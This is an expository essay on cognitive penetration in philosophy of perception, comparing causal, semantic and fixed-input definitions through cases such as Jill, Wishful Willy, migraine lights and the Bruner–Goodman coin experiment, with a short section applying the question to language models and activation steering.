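# Cognitive penetration: telling the influence of belief and context on thought from other causes

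## What cognitive penetration is and why its definition is disputed

Cognitive penetration is the direct influence of one mental state, such as a belief or a desire, on another. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly debated whether it occurs in perception, that is, whether what people believe or want can change how things look, sound or taste to them. Hardly anyone disputes that perception influences belief, since someone who sees a yellow banana will normally come to believe that a yellow banana is there. According to the entry on cognitive penetration in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the belief that bananas are yellow would penetrate perception if it caused a grey banana to look yellow. Whether such things happen is a matter for experiment, but experiments cannot settle it without a definition of which influences count, and the definitions in the literature disagree.

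An imaginary case from Susanna Siegel's *Cognitive Penetrability and Perceptual Justification* (2011) has shaped the discussion. Jill believes that Jack is angry at her. When she sees him, her belief makes his face look angry to her, and she takes this as further evidence that he is. Siegel retells the story in a blog post, *An epistemic puzzle*, where Jill starts with a groundless fear instead, and adds that anyone else who looked at Jack would see a neutral expression.

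The other case is Chris Tucker's, from *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* (2014). Wishful Willy wants gold, and his desire makes a yellow pebble look to him like a gold nugget. The case resembles an earlier one by the philosopher Peter Markie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Penetrability of Perception and Epistemic Justification* describes a version of it in which an expert prospector and a novice look at the same nugget in a pan. The expert spent a long time consciously applying a list of rules for identifying gold, until he could just see that a nugget was gold. The novice has only a general sense of what gold looks like, but he craves a discovery. Both now have the experience of seeing gold, which depends on training in the expert's case and on craving in the novice's.

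Penetration need not be a defect. Siegel mentions a radiologist to whom an X-ray looks different than it does to an untrained person, and who learns more from it as a result. The cases of Jill and Willy are more troubling because of what they go on to believe, and many philosophers took up the topic to ask whether experiences like theirs can justify a belief. Siegel says her examples are probably not actual, but not far-fetched either.

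### Perception, belief and seemings

All these stories assume that perception differs from cognition. Stokes (2013), in *Cognitive penetrability of perception*, distinguishes them by function and by feel, without claiming that the distinction is uncontroversial. The function of vision is to inform a person about the colour, shape and location of the things around her, which is why a visual hallucination counts as a malfunction. Beliefs need not concern her present surroundings. A person in Toronto can have beliefs about Vancouver, the past, and things nobody could see, such as Sweden's gross domestic product. She keeps these beliefs when blindfolded, and uses them in decisions such as whether to buy a house. There is also something it is like to taste blue cheese or hear wind in a pine tree, but apparently nothing it is like to believe that St. John's is the oldest city in Canada. Stokes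 acknowledges that some philosophers think beliefs do have a feel.

The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that things can look different from how a person believes them to be. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and the lines look unequal. As the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1999) points out in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and knows that they are equal. Pylyshyn took stubborn illusions of this kind as one reason to think that no belief can affect an important part of vision. The illusion alone does not establish this, because other beliefs might alter other appearances even if this belief fails to correct this one.

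Philosophers who write about justification use the word "seeming" for a state in which something appears to the subject to be true, whether or not she believes it. Tucker's introduction to *Seemings and Justification* (2013) gives the example of a stick half under water, which seems bent even to people who know it is straight. Seemings need not be perceptual. A man may seem to remember eating cereal for breakfast, and it seems obvious to most people that 2 + 2 = 4.

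There is less agreement about what a seeming is. It can hardly be a belief, since the stick seems bent even to someone who believes it is straight. Some philosophers say it is an inclination to believe, and Tucker reports several objections to this from Michael Huemer, a leading defender of the view that seemings justify beliefs. A person can grow so used to the bent-stick illusion that she no longer feels inclined to believe it, though the stick still seems bent. Seemings also explain inclinations to believe. She is inclined to believe that there is a computer in front of her because it seems that way, and this would explain nothing if the seeming and the inclination were the same state. Finally, a person may be inclined to believe something because he wants it to be true, even though it does not seem true. This last objection distinguishes Willy, to whom the pebble seems to be gold, from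 an ordinary wishful thinker, who is only inclined to believe that it is.

Tucker takes seemings to be a special kind of experience with a distinctive feel. Critics object that they cannot find this feel when they look for it. Some of them propose instead that to have a seeming is to take some other mental state, such as a visual image of a blue uniform, as evidence that something is true.

Tucker also separates seemings from sensations. Suppose he and a stranger both look at his wife. Their mental pictures of her face might be exactly alike, yet it seems obvious to him, but not to the stranger, that she is his wife. If that is right, Willy's desire might have altered his sensation, making the pebble look yellower or shinier than it would to a bystander. Or his sensation might be the same as the bystander's, and the desire might have altered only what the pebble seems to him to be. The Internet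 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on the subject often count a change in either the sensation or the seeming as a change in perceptual experience. A philosopher who thinks that experience presents only things like colour, shape and motion will not count a change in the seeming alone.

An opponent of cognitive penetration can therefore redescribe the examples, and Siegel lists several ways to do it. Perhaps Jack's face looks neutral to Jill and she simply believes that he is angry. Perhaps she is wrong about her own experience, and believes that his face looks angry to her when it does not. Or his face may really have some angry-looking feature, which she notices only because she is primed to look for it. The same doubt applies to experimental results. In 1947, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman found that children from lower-income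 families perceived coins as larger than neutral discs of the same size. This is penetration if the coins looked larger because the children thought them valuable, but not if the coins looked the same size as the discs and the children only judged them to be larger.

### Why a causal link is too little

A belief or desire can cause an experience without penetrating it, so cognitive penetration cannot be defined as this kind of causation alone. Stokes gives the example of wanting some chocolate and believing there is some in the cupboard. The desire and the belief together send him to the cupboard, and soon he is seeing, smelling and tasting chocolate. He would not have had these experiences without those mental states, but the example is compatible with the view that perception is closed to belief. That view concerns how the chocolate tastes once it is in his mouth, and it implies that the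 taste will be the same whatever he thinks about chocolate. On this view, an expert chocolatier with a similar tongue and nose should taste what Stokes tastes and merely make better judgements about it.

A person who wants to watch television turns her head and sees the television instead of a laptop. Siegel's cyclist, disturbed by a dead squirrel in the road, looks elsewhere. In both examples, a mental state affects where the person looks, but the eyes and visual system then work as they would for anyone facing the same way. If such cases counted as cognitive penetration, every voluntary glance would be an example, and the claim that penetration occurs would be trivially true.

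A definition has to say what makes an influence direct enough to count as cognitive penetration, and proposals differ on this. Tucker requires that the whole chain of causes from the influencing state to the influenced one lie within the subject, which rules out a chain that passes through something outside the subject, such as a cupboard. Pylyshyn requires that the effect make sense given what the belief or desire is about. Others compare people who receive the same input through similar senses and ask whether their experiences could still differ.

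Attention is hard for all of these definitions to classify. Turning the head is plainly an action, but people can also shift their attention from one side of a picture to the other without moving their eyes. This shift happens entirely inside the person, yet it may only select what gets looked at, as turning the head does. Siegel grants that effects on attention are penetration in a broad sense, but defines the term to exclude them, mainly to keep her discussion manageable. This is reasonable in a paper about justification, but someone interested in how the mind is built, or in whether scientists with rival theories can make the same observations, might define the term differently.

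### Narrow and wide senses

The definition is disputed partly because the term was first used for a different purpose. Pylyshyn coined it, and it was in print by 1979, when his paper on mental imagery, *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, referred to a workshop talk of January 1978. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found that the time people need to compare two figures at different angles grows in proportion to the angle, as if they were turning a picture in the head at a steady speed. Many psychologists concluded that the brain has a fixed mechanism for turning whole images. Pylyshyn replied that such a mechanism ought to turn every figure at the same speed, whatever the person was going to do with it afterwards. He asked people to judge whether one figure formed part of another. In his second experiment, with only four subjects, the apparent speed was 121 degrees a second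 when the part was easy to pick out and 54 when it was hard. He concluded that people work through the image piece by piece rather than rotating it as a rigid whole.

Cognitive penetration was the general test behind this argument. Pylyshyn reasoned that if beliefs and interpretations can alter a mental process, no fixed mechanism fully explains it. His *Computation and cognition* (1980) calls a mental function of any kind, perceptual or not, cognitively impenetrable if goals, beliefs, inferences and tacit knowledge cannot influence it. In 1999 he still listed solving crossword puzzles and reading the newspaper as penetrable activities, because changing a person's beliefs changes how she does them. He thought that most psychological processes are penetrable, and that this makes it bold to claim that a large part of vision is not.

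Later philosophers, including Stokes explicitly, mostly use the term in a narrow sense, in which only a perceptual experience can be penetrated. Tucker uses a wide sense, in which a belief can be penetrated too. When a man believes there is a goat in front of him because he seems to see one, Tucker counts the seeming as penetrating the belief. Penetration in the wide sense is common because it occurs throughout ordinary inference, while penetration in the narrow sense may never happen. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about Jill and still disagree about whether her case is cognitive penetration. If Jack's face looks neutral to her and her old belief merely produces a new belief about his mood, her case counts as penetration only in the wide sense.

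People who deny cognitive penetration may also be denying different things. Pylyshyn claims only that early vision is impenetrable, by which he means the stage of processing that works out the shapes and surfaces of things in three dimensions. He accepts that vision as a whole is penetrable, through attention before early vision and recognition after it. Evidence that beliefs change how things look would therefore refute the claim that experience is impenetrable, but it might not refute Pylyshyn's claim about early vision.

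### The same question about a language model

The wide sense does not mention eyes or ears, so one can try applying it to a system that has neither, such as a language model. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a network of simple computing units joined by connections, each of which carries a number called a weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that training adjusts the weights little by little, over an enormous quantity of text, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the longer text. The model's context is everything it has been given or has produced so far in one session.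 Instructions are the parts of the context that tell the model what to do, and they may come from the company that built a product on the model or from the person using it. A freshly trained model continues text well but is bad at following instructions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. While processing a context, the model also computes many temporary numbers, called activations, which differ from one context to the next while the weights stay the same.

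Researchers can change those activations directly. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations while the model is running, without changing the weights (*In-Distribution Steering*, 2025). *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the operation as *h* + *αv*, where *h* is the activations at one layer and one position in the text, *v* is the vector, and *α* is the strength of the steering. A common way to find *v*, also used in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference between their average activations. Adding the vector then shifts the model's output towards one side of the contrast or the other, while the context stays the same. Exactly why steering works remains unclear,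 according to the same paper.

One question about Jill and Willy also applies to language models, even though philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs or anything else that deserves to be called thought. If X changed what a subject sees, thinks or says, was X part of the subject's thinking or something done to the subject? For Jill, X is a belief, and for Willy, a desire. For a language model, X might be a sentence in its instructions, a tendency that training left in the weights, or a vector that an engineer added halfway through the computation. The sentence and the vector both come from outside the model, but the sentence has its effect through what it means, while the vector enters in the middle of the processing, where a person's own beliefs and desires would have their effect.

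## Tucker's definition: a causal chain within the subject

In his 2014 paper on Wishful Willy, Tucker writes that a cognitive state C1 penetrates another, C2, when C1 at least partly causes C2 in an internal way, where a causal chain is internal if and only if it lies entirely within the subject. He says "partly" because no desire produces an experience on its own. Willy also needs a pebble in front of him and enough light to see it. The pebble and the light are outside him, but they are separate causes of his seeming, not links in the chain that starts from his desire.

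Tucker uses a light switch as an example of a chain that is not internal. He wants the light to be on, so he flips the switch, the light comes on, and it then seems to him that the light is on. His desire causes the seeming, but only by way of the switch and the light. The chain leading to the belief about the goat is internal, because nothing outside the man comes between his seeming to see a goat and his believing that one is there.

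A third example involves a child who badly wants to find Easter eggs. Without moving her eyes or head, she attends to features of her visual imagery that indicate an egg and that she would otherwise have missed. It then seems to her that an egg is nearby. Tucker counts this as penetration by desire, although other definitions exclude shifts of attention. He adds that this penetration is not obviously a problem and may make her better at recognising eggs.

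Tucker claimed only that the definition was good enough for one argument, about whether experiences like Willy's can justify beliefs. In a footnote, he writes that it "needs refinement in all sorts of ways" and is essentially the same as a definition by Stokes.

### Stokes's version

Stokes (2011), in *Perceiving and desiring*, begins with football fans in English pubs. An Arsenal defender had blocked a shot by a Manchester United striker, either with his head, which is allowed, or with his elbow, which is not. The replays did not settle the matter for neutral viewers. Devoted Arsenal fans reported seeing the ball hit his head, while devoted United fans reported seeing it hit his elbow. Stokes thinks that if some of these reports were honest, they describe good candidates for experiences that desire has changed. On his definition, desire penetrates a perceptual experience if and only if the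 experience causally depends on a desire or similar state, and the causal link between them is internal.

In his 2013 paper, Stokes extended this from desires to cognitive states in general, and required the link to be "internal and mental". Unlike Tucker's definition, his covers only penetration in the narrow sense, so the belief about the goat does not qualify. It also requires every link to be mental as well as inside the subject, so a chain that ran through someone's liver could satisfy Tucker's definition but not Stokes's.

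Neither philosopher limits the length of the chain. A desire might first change a belief, which then changes how something looks. Stokes finds this less striking than a desire that acts on experience directly, but he still counts it as cognitive penetration.

Stokes also explains that causal dependence can mean either that the person would not have had the experience without the desire, or that the desire made the experience more likely. He accepts either meaning, provided that the dependence is internal. Without that condition, whether a desire penetrates an experience could depend on what someone else would have done. Someone who wants to smell the sea and goes to the coast would normally not have smelled it without the desire, but if a friend would have dragged him there anyway, he would have smelled it regardless. The internal condition rules out penetration in both cases, because his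 desire affected his experience by way of the trip to the coast.

The same condition excludes stranger cases, in which a person wants a certain experience and gets it by taking a drug, hiring a back-alley neurosurgeon, or entering an Experience Machine, an imaginary device that supplies experiences on demand. Stokes describes the desire in such cases as "screened off" because it leads to an action in the outside world, which then produces the experience while the desire plays no further part. Someone who took the same drug by mistake would probably have the same experience.

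### The definition as a condition on causal paths

A single desire can act by several routes. In a later chapter, *Dogmatism and the Epistemology of Covert Selection*, Tucker imagines walking down a street with a strong desire for dessert. The desire makes him turn to look at the window of a pastry shop. When he faces forward again, it keeps his attention on the pastries at the edge of his view. Finally, if human brains allow it, the desire makes the pastries look closer than they are. This last effect is clearly penetration, while turning to look clearly is not. Since the same desire may both penetrate his experience and act on it from outside, each route has to be judged separately.

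A causal graph can distinguish the routes by which C1 might affect C2. Each dot stands for a relevant state or event, and arrows run from each cause to its immediate effects. A line encloses the dots for states and events within the subject. On Tucker's definition, C1 penetrates C2 if at least one path of arrows leads from C1 to C2 without crossing the line, and C1 makes a difference to C2 along that path. Paths that cross the line are irrelevant. Stokes would also require that C2 be a perceptual experience and that every dot on the path stand for a mental state or event.

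In *Path-Specific Effects*, Weinberger defines the effect of a cause along a path, roughly, as how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if only that path transmitted the change. The standard example is the birth control pill, which increases the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot) by producing a chemical in the blood, and decreases it by preventing pregnancy. If these effects cancelled exactly, the pill would not change the overall risk, but it would still increase the risk along the chemical path. Similarly, a desire could penetrate someone's experiences without making them more common overall.

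Suppose, using invented numbers, that Willy has a 0.20 chance of seeming to see gold on a walk by the stream when he does not want any, and a 0.50 chance when he does. The desire adds 0.30. Some of this increase comes from his behaviour, since a man who wants gold goes to the places where yellow pebbles collect and looks hard at them. Now suppose that Willy has the desire, but the scene and his gaze stay exactly as they would have been without it, and his chance of seeming to see gold is 0.30. Then 0.10 of the increase comes through a causal chain inside Willy, and the other 0.20 comes through his actions. The desire penetrates his seemings, although most of its effect is not penetration. If the chance had stayed at 0.20 with the scene and gaze fixed, his actions would have screened off the desire completely.

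This calculation is a form of causal mediation analysis. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) describes the traditional approach as dividing the average effect of a treatment into direct and indirect effects. *Path-Specific Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2022) argues that it is a mistake to treat these two parts as independent contributions, like two people's shares of a restaurant bill.

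The missing number is Willy's chance of a gold-seeming when his desire affects where he walks and looks but does not affect his seemings from within. Moretti, in *Cognitive Penetrability*, uses a similar comparison to test whether a prospector's desire penetrates his experience of a pebble. The comparison is with a counterpart who looks at the same pebble in the same conditions, but who either lacks the desire or has one that doesn't affect his seemings. The table shows two possible values for the missing number, 0.40 and 0.25, both consistent with what has been said about Willy so far.

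| Scene and gaze | Does the desire act inside Willy? | Chance if the routes add up | Chance if the routes interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they would be without the desire | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| As they would be without the desire | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| As the desire makes them | No | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| As the desire makes them | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the effects of the two routes add up, the internal route contributes 0.10 wherever Willy looks. If they interact, it contributes 0.10 in the places where he would have looked anyway, but 0.25 in the places where his desire takes him. His actions then contribute 0.20 if the desire also acts through the internal route, and 0.05 if it doesn't. The routes could interact in this way if the desire made only yellowish pebbles look like gold and also led him to where those pebbles are. Half of the total increase, 0.15, would then need both routes together,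 and there would be no causal basis for assigning it to either one.

So there may be no unique answer to how much of a desire's influence is penetration. It is easier to tell whether the desire penetrated a particular seeming. When Willy looks at one pebble from one spot, we can ask whether the same pebble, with his gaze unchanged, would have been less likely to look like gold without the desire's influence inside him.

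### Worry, migraine and flashes of light

Holding the scene and Willy's gaze fixed rules out causal routes through the outside world, but it leaves every route inside his body, including any that have little to do with his mind. In the standard example, from Macpherson's *Cognitive Penetration of Colour Experience* (2012), someone believes that she has an important exam today. The belief causes stress, the stress brings on a migraine, and the migraine makes her see flashing lights at the edge of her vision.

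Each of these events happens within the subject, so the case satisfies Tucker's 2014 definition. Tucker does not want this result, and he writes in his later chapter that no one regards the case as cognitive penetration.

Stokes's requirement that the link be mental may not exclude the migraine case, even though a migraine presumably involves bodily changes that are not mental. Stokes himself raises the problem with a version in which the belief about the exam causes the pain of a migraine, and the pain causes everything to look reddish. Pain is a mental state, so this chain seems to be both internal and mental. In actual migraines, some bodily disturbance may instead cause both the pain and the tint, but a definition also has to deal with a possible person in whom the pain itself causes the tint.

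Macpherson's own remedy is to require that the content of the belief make its effect on experience intelligible. This excludes the exam case, because the belief that the exam is today doesn't make sense of flashing lights. Stokes rejects this kind of requirement on other grounds and doesn't add another clause instead. He grants that his definition may have counterexamples, notes that this is a familiar difficulty in philosophy, and turns to why cognitive penetration would matter if it occurred. In the later *Cognitive penetration and the perception of colour*, he declines to commit to any existing definition, including his own, and settles for a rough description on which the effect must be "non-trivially direct".

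Tucker revised his definition in the later chapter, where C1 must cause C2 through "an unbroken series of processing". In his retelling of the migraine story, the belief about the test causes anxiety, which causes certain chemical changes, which trigger spotty vision. The chemical changes are not processing, so the chain is broken and the case does not count as cognitive penetration. This gives the right verdict, but only if there is some way to tell processing from other causes. Tucker admits in a footnote, "Nobody seems to have a good answer to that question". Being chemical cannot disqualify a link, because brain cells use chemicals to signal to one another whenever a person thinks or sees. Tucker calls the changes in the migraine case "mere" chemical changes, and a full definition would have to explain what makes them "mere".

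One plausible explanation is that a migraine carries no information from the belief to the experience, since any equally stressful belief would have produced the same lights. In *Cognitive Penetration and Predictive Coding*, Macpherson gives a second migraine example, in which the stressful belief is that aliens might invade and the flashing lights happen to resemble those of a spaceship. The belief and the experience match only by chance, because worry about an exam would have caused the same lights. She considers two further conditions that would exclude this case. The first requires any intermediate state to have its content because the original belief has the content it does. The second requires content to pass directly from the belief, through any intermediate states, into the experience.

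The philosopher Athanassios Raftopoulos has proposed a similar account, which Lyons (2020) quotes in *The cognitive impenetrability of early vision*. It keeps the requirement that the chain lie entirely within the subject and adds others, including that perceptual processes must use the information in C1 while they are running. Lyons complains that Raftopoulos never quite states a definition, and tries to assemble one for him. He also suspects that if anyone could say exactly what it means to use information in this way, the requirement of a chain within the subject might become unnecessary. If so, that requirement was only a rough guide to whether the processes that produce an experience draw on what the person believes or wants.

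### Slow learning through practice

Changes in experience can also take months and involve a lot of outdoor activity. Stokes, in *Towards a consequentialist understanding of cognitive penetration*, describes a person who learns to recognise pine trees by looking at them from different angles and distances and asking a trained spotter for advice. By the end, pine trees look different to her. Much of this process takes place outside her, in the woods, though it is natural to say that what she has learned has changed what she sees.

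Stokes describes two ways to understand this and doesn't choose between them. The walks and conversations may be links in the chain between her knowledge and her later experience, in which case the chain is not internal and his definition excludes the example. Or they may only be how she acquired the ability to recognise pines. That ability then changes her experience from within, so the example qualifies.

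On the causal graph, both descriptions seem correct, because they concern different starting points. If C1 is the wish to learn about trees that she had in the spring, every causal path from it to the way pines look to her in the autumn includes her walks in the woods, so the wish does not penetrate her autumn experience. If C1 is instead her present grasp of what pines look like, no walk comes between it and the look of the tree in front of her. Tucker notes that philosophers usually count possession of a concept as a cognitive state, so this grasp is a suitable C1. If it does alter how the tree looks, it penetrates her experience. The same analysis can be applied to Markie's expert prospector.

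Inverting lenses, goggles that turn the visual world upside down, are harder to classify. In experiments since the 1890s, people who put them on were badly disoriented at first, but could typically judge and act normally after about a week. The philosopher Paul Churchland took this as evidence that learning can change perception over time. Jerry Fodor, who defended the view that belief doesn't influence perception, replied that the sensory system had recalibrated itself. Stokes also mentions a doubt about whether the world ever came to look upright to these people, since they may have learned to cope while still seeing it upside down.

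Suppose the world did come to look upright. As Stokes points out, the wearer believes all along that it is the right way up, because she knows what the lenses do. But seven days of moving about and seeing the results separate her belief at the start of the week from the upright look at the end, so the route from that earlier belief is not internal. For penetration to occur at the end of the week, some cognitive state she has then must be helping to make the world look upright. If Fodor is right, there is no such state, because the visual system itself has changed. One sign of this would be that the world still looked upright to her after she had forgotten about the lenses. The example would then fail to be penetration because no suitable C1 exists, not because the learning took a week.

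### A notebook that might be part of the subject

The examples so far rest on an assumption about where the subject ends. A light switch is plainly outside Tucker, but it is less clear whether the things people use to remember and think are outside them. Suppose a prospector with a failing memory writes whatever he learns in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on their memories. In the spring he comes to believe there is gold at the north bend of the stream, and writes it down. By the autumn he has forgotten. He reads the note, expects to find gold, and a yellow pebble at the bend looks to him like a nugget. Did his belief in the spring penetrate his experience in the autumn?

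If the subject ends at the skin, the chain left him, because it ran through paper and ink. But some philosophers hold that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if he uses it the way others use memory. On their view, the note may itself have been his belief all summer, and the chain may never have left him. Tucker's definition includes no account of what belongs to a subject, so the answer depends on the account the reader already accepts.

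The word "mental" in Stokes's definition does not settle the question either. Because some events in the learner's walks among the pines are external to the perceiver, Stokes infers that they are not mental. That inference seems safe for the walks, but applying it to the notebook assumes that whatever is external to the perceiver is not mental, which these philosophers deny.

Another reason to exclude the notebook is that the prospector has to open it and look at the page, much as Tucker has to flip the switch. This action might disqualify the route no matter who or what the notebook belongs to. A memory chip in the prospector's skull that fed the same note straight to his brain would need no such action, and it would also be inside his skin. Someone who accepts the chip but not the notebook should therefore say whether the difference that matters is how he gets the information or where he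 keeps it.

This uncertainty affects only the belief he had in the spring. Once he has read the note, he expects gold, and on any view that expectation is his own state. If the expectation makes the pebble look like a nugget without his doing anything further, it penetrates his experience.

### A desire that someone else put there

Suppose a surgeon implants a desire for gold in Willy while he is asleep. When Willy later goes to the stream, the desire makes a yellow pebble look to him like a nugget, as in the original story. This is cognitive penetration on Tucker's definition because the chain from the desire (C1) to the seeming (C2) lies entirely within Willy. The surgery doesn't change this, since it happened before C1 and the definition restricts only the route from C1 to C2.

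The back-alley neurosurgeon in Stokes's paper operates on a customer who already wants a certain experience and has hired him to provide it. The customer has the experience as a result of the operation. This is not penetration, because the operation comes between the desire and the experience. Both stories contain a desire, an operation and an experience, but only the earlier one counts as penetration because the order is different.

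An outsider might also produce the experience directly, without the desire. Tucker imagines a mad scientist who uses a computer to give someone perceptual experiences that feel genuine. If the victim's own beliefs and desires play no part in this, nothing penetrates the experiences. Moretti similarly contrasts a demon who makes someone see a cat with a belief like Jill's. The demon is an abnormal cause outside the person, whereas Jill's belief is a state of her own that interferes with her normal visual processes.

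The implanted desire belongs with Jill's belief even though a stranger put it there. The definition would exclude far too much if C1 had to originate within the subject, since hardly any belief or desire does. The man's seeming that there is a goat in front of him presumably comes from a goat in a field, and it still penetrates his belief. Willy's original desire may owe something to his parents, or to stories about people who struck it rich.

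In the causal graph, the surgeon adds an arrow that ends at the desire. To measure the desire's effect along the internal path, we compare Willy with and without the desire's influence, so it does not matter how he came to have it. If the implanted desire is otherwise just like one he might have developed himself, the internal effect in the illustration is still 0.10. If the surgeon had also interfered with Willy's visual system so that everything looked yellower, more pebbles would look like gold after the operation, but part of the increase would not come through the desire and so would not count as penetration by it.

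The surgeon may have operated because he wanted Willy to see gold. His intention would then have caused Willy's seeming without penetrating it, because the causal path starts in one person and ends in another. The desire he implanted did penetrate the seeming. Under Tucker's definition, a single series of events can therefore be both the surgeon's manipulation of Willy and the influence of one of Willy's mental states on another. Telling whether the resulting belief in gold is Willy's own doing or the surgeon's requires a criterion that takes into account where the desire came from.

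## Rival definitions: fitting content, fixed input and consequences

Tucker and Stokes define cognitive penetration by the route an influence takes and put no condition on what the states at either end are about. If Willy's desire for gold made the pebble look like a frog, by a route wholly inside his mind, that would be penetration too. On Pylyshyn's semantic criterion, by contrast, a belief or desire penetrates a process only if its effect makes sense given what the belief or desire is about.

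### How heart rate led to the semantic criterion

Pylyshyn did not include this condition at first. In 1980 he wanted to separate the mind's fixed equipment, which he called its functional architecture, from the representations and procedures a person uses on a given occasion. The distinction is like the one between a computer's fixed circuits and the many programs it can run. By his test, a process that beliefs and goals could influence was cognitive, and psychologists would have to explain it by what the person represents. Any other process belonged to the architecture, and a biological explanation would be enough.

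Several critics, including the philosophers John Haugeland and Georges Rey, replied that this test counted far too many processes as cognitive. Stokes illustrates the objection with someone who believes there is a monster under his bed. The belief may quicken his heartbeat or upset his stomach, so by the 1980 test heart rate and digestion would be cognitive processes.

In 1984 Pylyshyn revised the test so that an influence counted only if explaining it required talk of rules and representations. Once a belief about monsters has frightened the man, a physiologist can trace the effect on his heartbeat through nerves and hormones without referring to what he believes, so the heartbeat no longer qualifies. By 1999, Pylyshyn had arrived at the wording that most later writers quote. If a system is penetrable, the function it computes is sensitive to the organism's goals and beliefs "in a semantically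 coherent way", which means that the change bears some logical relation to what the person knows. This is only a necessary condition, so an effect could satisfy it without being penetration.

### Two readings of the criterion

Stokes finds two readings of "semantically coherent" in Pylyshyn's work. On the stricter one, the content of the belief must support an inference to the content of the experience. Stokes imagines holding an unripe banana that looks yellow to him because he believes it is yellow. The belief and the experience have roughly the same content, so the inference is easy. On the looser reading, the content of the belief only has to affect the experience in some non-arbitrary way. Someone who knew enough should be able to work out how the content of the belief shaped what the person sees.

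The banana case passes both tests, but Willy's pebble passes only the looser one. Wanting gold does not support the claim that the pebble is gold, so his desire fails the stricter test. But anyone can understand why that desire would make the pebble look like gold rather than silver, which is enough for the looser test.

The looser reading is probably closer to what Pylyshyn meant. In a note to his 1999 paper, he counts rules of thumb and even guessing as rational in his sense, because they do not transform representations arbitrarily. He also lists goals and values among the states that might penetrate vision, but desires could hardly ever penetrate anything if penetration required an inference from their content.

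Stokes objects to both readings. The stricter one makes penetration a rational relation, in which one state gives a reason for another, yet many philosophers worry about penetration because it may be irrational. If the belief that a banana is yellow made it look blue, this would be at least as bad for a person's grasp of the world as the original case, but the semantic criterion would exclude it. Stokes thinks the looser reading confuses what penetration is with how we might detect it. If beliefs alter experience, the consequences follow whether or not anyone could work out how the contents are related.

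Stokes's main complaint is that the criterion presupposes the computational theory of mind, according to which thinking is computation over representations. Pylyshyn devised the criterion to mark off the processes that such a theory should explain. But people who reject that theory also want to know whether beliefs change what we see, and Stokes thinks they need a neutral definition. He grants that Pylyshyn, who coined the term, may define it however he likes, but adds that the debate has since come to concern a phenomenon that interests people for reasons of their own.

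Gross (2017) gives a better reply in *Cognitive Penetration and Attention*. Pylyshyn wanted to know whether vision is continuous with thought, as the psychologist Jerome Bruner and the New Look movement of the 1940s and 1950s had claimed. Bruner held that perceiving is a kind of problem solving that takes its evidence partly from the senses and partly from needs, expectations and beliefs. Beliefs affect one another in a distinctive way. For example, a woman who believes that a shop shuts at five and learns that it is now six will conclude that the shop is shut. Vision would be part of her thinking to the extent that her beliefs affected early vision in this way, but not if they affected it only as a fright affects the stomach.

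This question can interest people who don't accept that thinking is computation, so the reply gives the semantic criterion a motive that Stokes overlooks. Gross does describe early vision as a set of computations, and he requires that the computations themselves take the content of the belief into account. It is not enough that the belief affects something else that then affects them. But the question can be restated without the computational vocabulary. The criterion still doesn't suit every purpose, because someone who asks whether Jill can trust her eyes has little reason to care whether her vision works like her reasoning.

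### Children and coins

The choice of definition affects whether the result of the New Look's most famous experiment, which Bruner and Cecile Goodman published in 1947, counts as cognitive penetration. As Stokes describes it, each child faced a wooden box with a glass front and turned a knob at its lower right corner to change the size of a patch of light. The child tried to match the patch to an object held in the left hand, six inches to the left of the patch and level with it. Some children held coins worth between 1 and 50 cents, and others held cardboard discs cut to correspond to the coins. After some practice, they could take as long as they liked.

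The children with cardboard discs matched them almost perfectly. Those with coins made the patch too large, by as much as 30 per cent compared with the other group. Bruner and Goodman then compared rich and poor children. Both groups overestimated the size of the coins, but the poor children overestimated it by as much as 50 per cent. Bruner and Goodman concluded that the coins looked bigger because the children valued or needed money. According to Pylyshyn, the article inspired about 300 experiments over the next decade.

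Suppose they were right about how the coins looked. On the causal definition, this is penetration, because a desire or value changed a perceptual experience with no intermediate step outside the child. Stokes considers three other explanations and finds each unlikely. The children were not misremembering the coin, because it was in view while they turned the knob. If they had seen it accurately and only misjudged it, they would have been looking at a patch plainly larger than the coin while reporting a match, and nobody seems to have been puzzled. There is also no obvious reason why they would have attended differently to coins than to cardboard. These replies are open to challenge, but they explain why someone who accepts the causal definition would count the experiment as evidence of penetration.

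The semantic criterion gives the opposite result. The child's desire has a content such as "I have money", the value she places on money has a content such as "money is good", and her experience has a content such as "this coin is so many millimetres across". The coin's size doesn't follow from money being good, and it still wouldn't if she believed that money is good instead of merely feeling it. Stokes thinks the looser reading gives the same result, because the two contents have no intelligible connection.

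That second verdict is less secure, because a child might also believe that half-dollars are big coins. If this belief made the coin look larger, the effect would be coherent. Bruner and Goodman varied the object in the child's hand and the child's wealth, but we can't tell from either comparison which of the child's mental states was responsible. So the semantic criterion excludes the experiment only if Bruner and Goodman were right that value or need caused the effect.

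### Holding the input fixed

Macpherson tests for penetration by comparing two people, or one person at two times. The same light reaches their eyes from the same object in the same conditions, their eyes are in the same state, and they attend to the same place. If their experiences could still differ because they believe or want different things, penetration is possible.

Macpherson's test is stricter than the earlier comparison between Willy and his counterpart, which held only the scene and the direction of gaze fixed. Suppose that fear widens a woman's pupils and the room looks brighter to her. The causal chain runs through her eyes without leaving her body, so the case satisfies Tucker's 2014 definition. It fails Macpherson's test because her eyes are not in the same state as a calm person's. Siegel's version of the comparison, which Stokes quotes, holds fixed the external conditions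 and the objects a person sees and attends to. It does not mention the state of the eyes, so read literally it would count her case as cognitive penetration.

Holding all these things fixed does not rule out the case of the exam and the migraine, so Macpherson also requires an intelligible link between the contents. Her full definition therefore includes a version of the semantic criterion.

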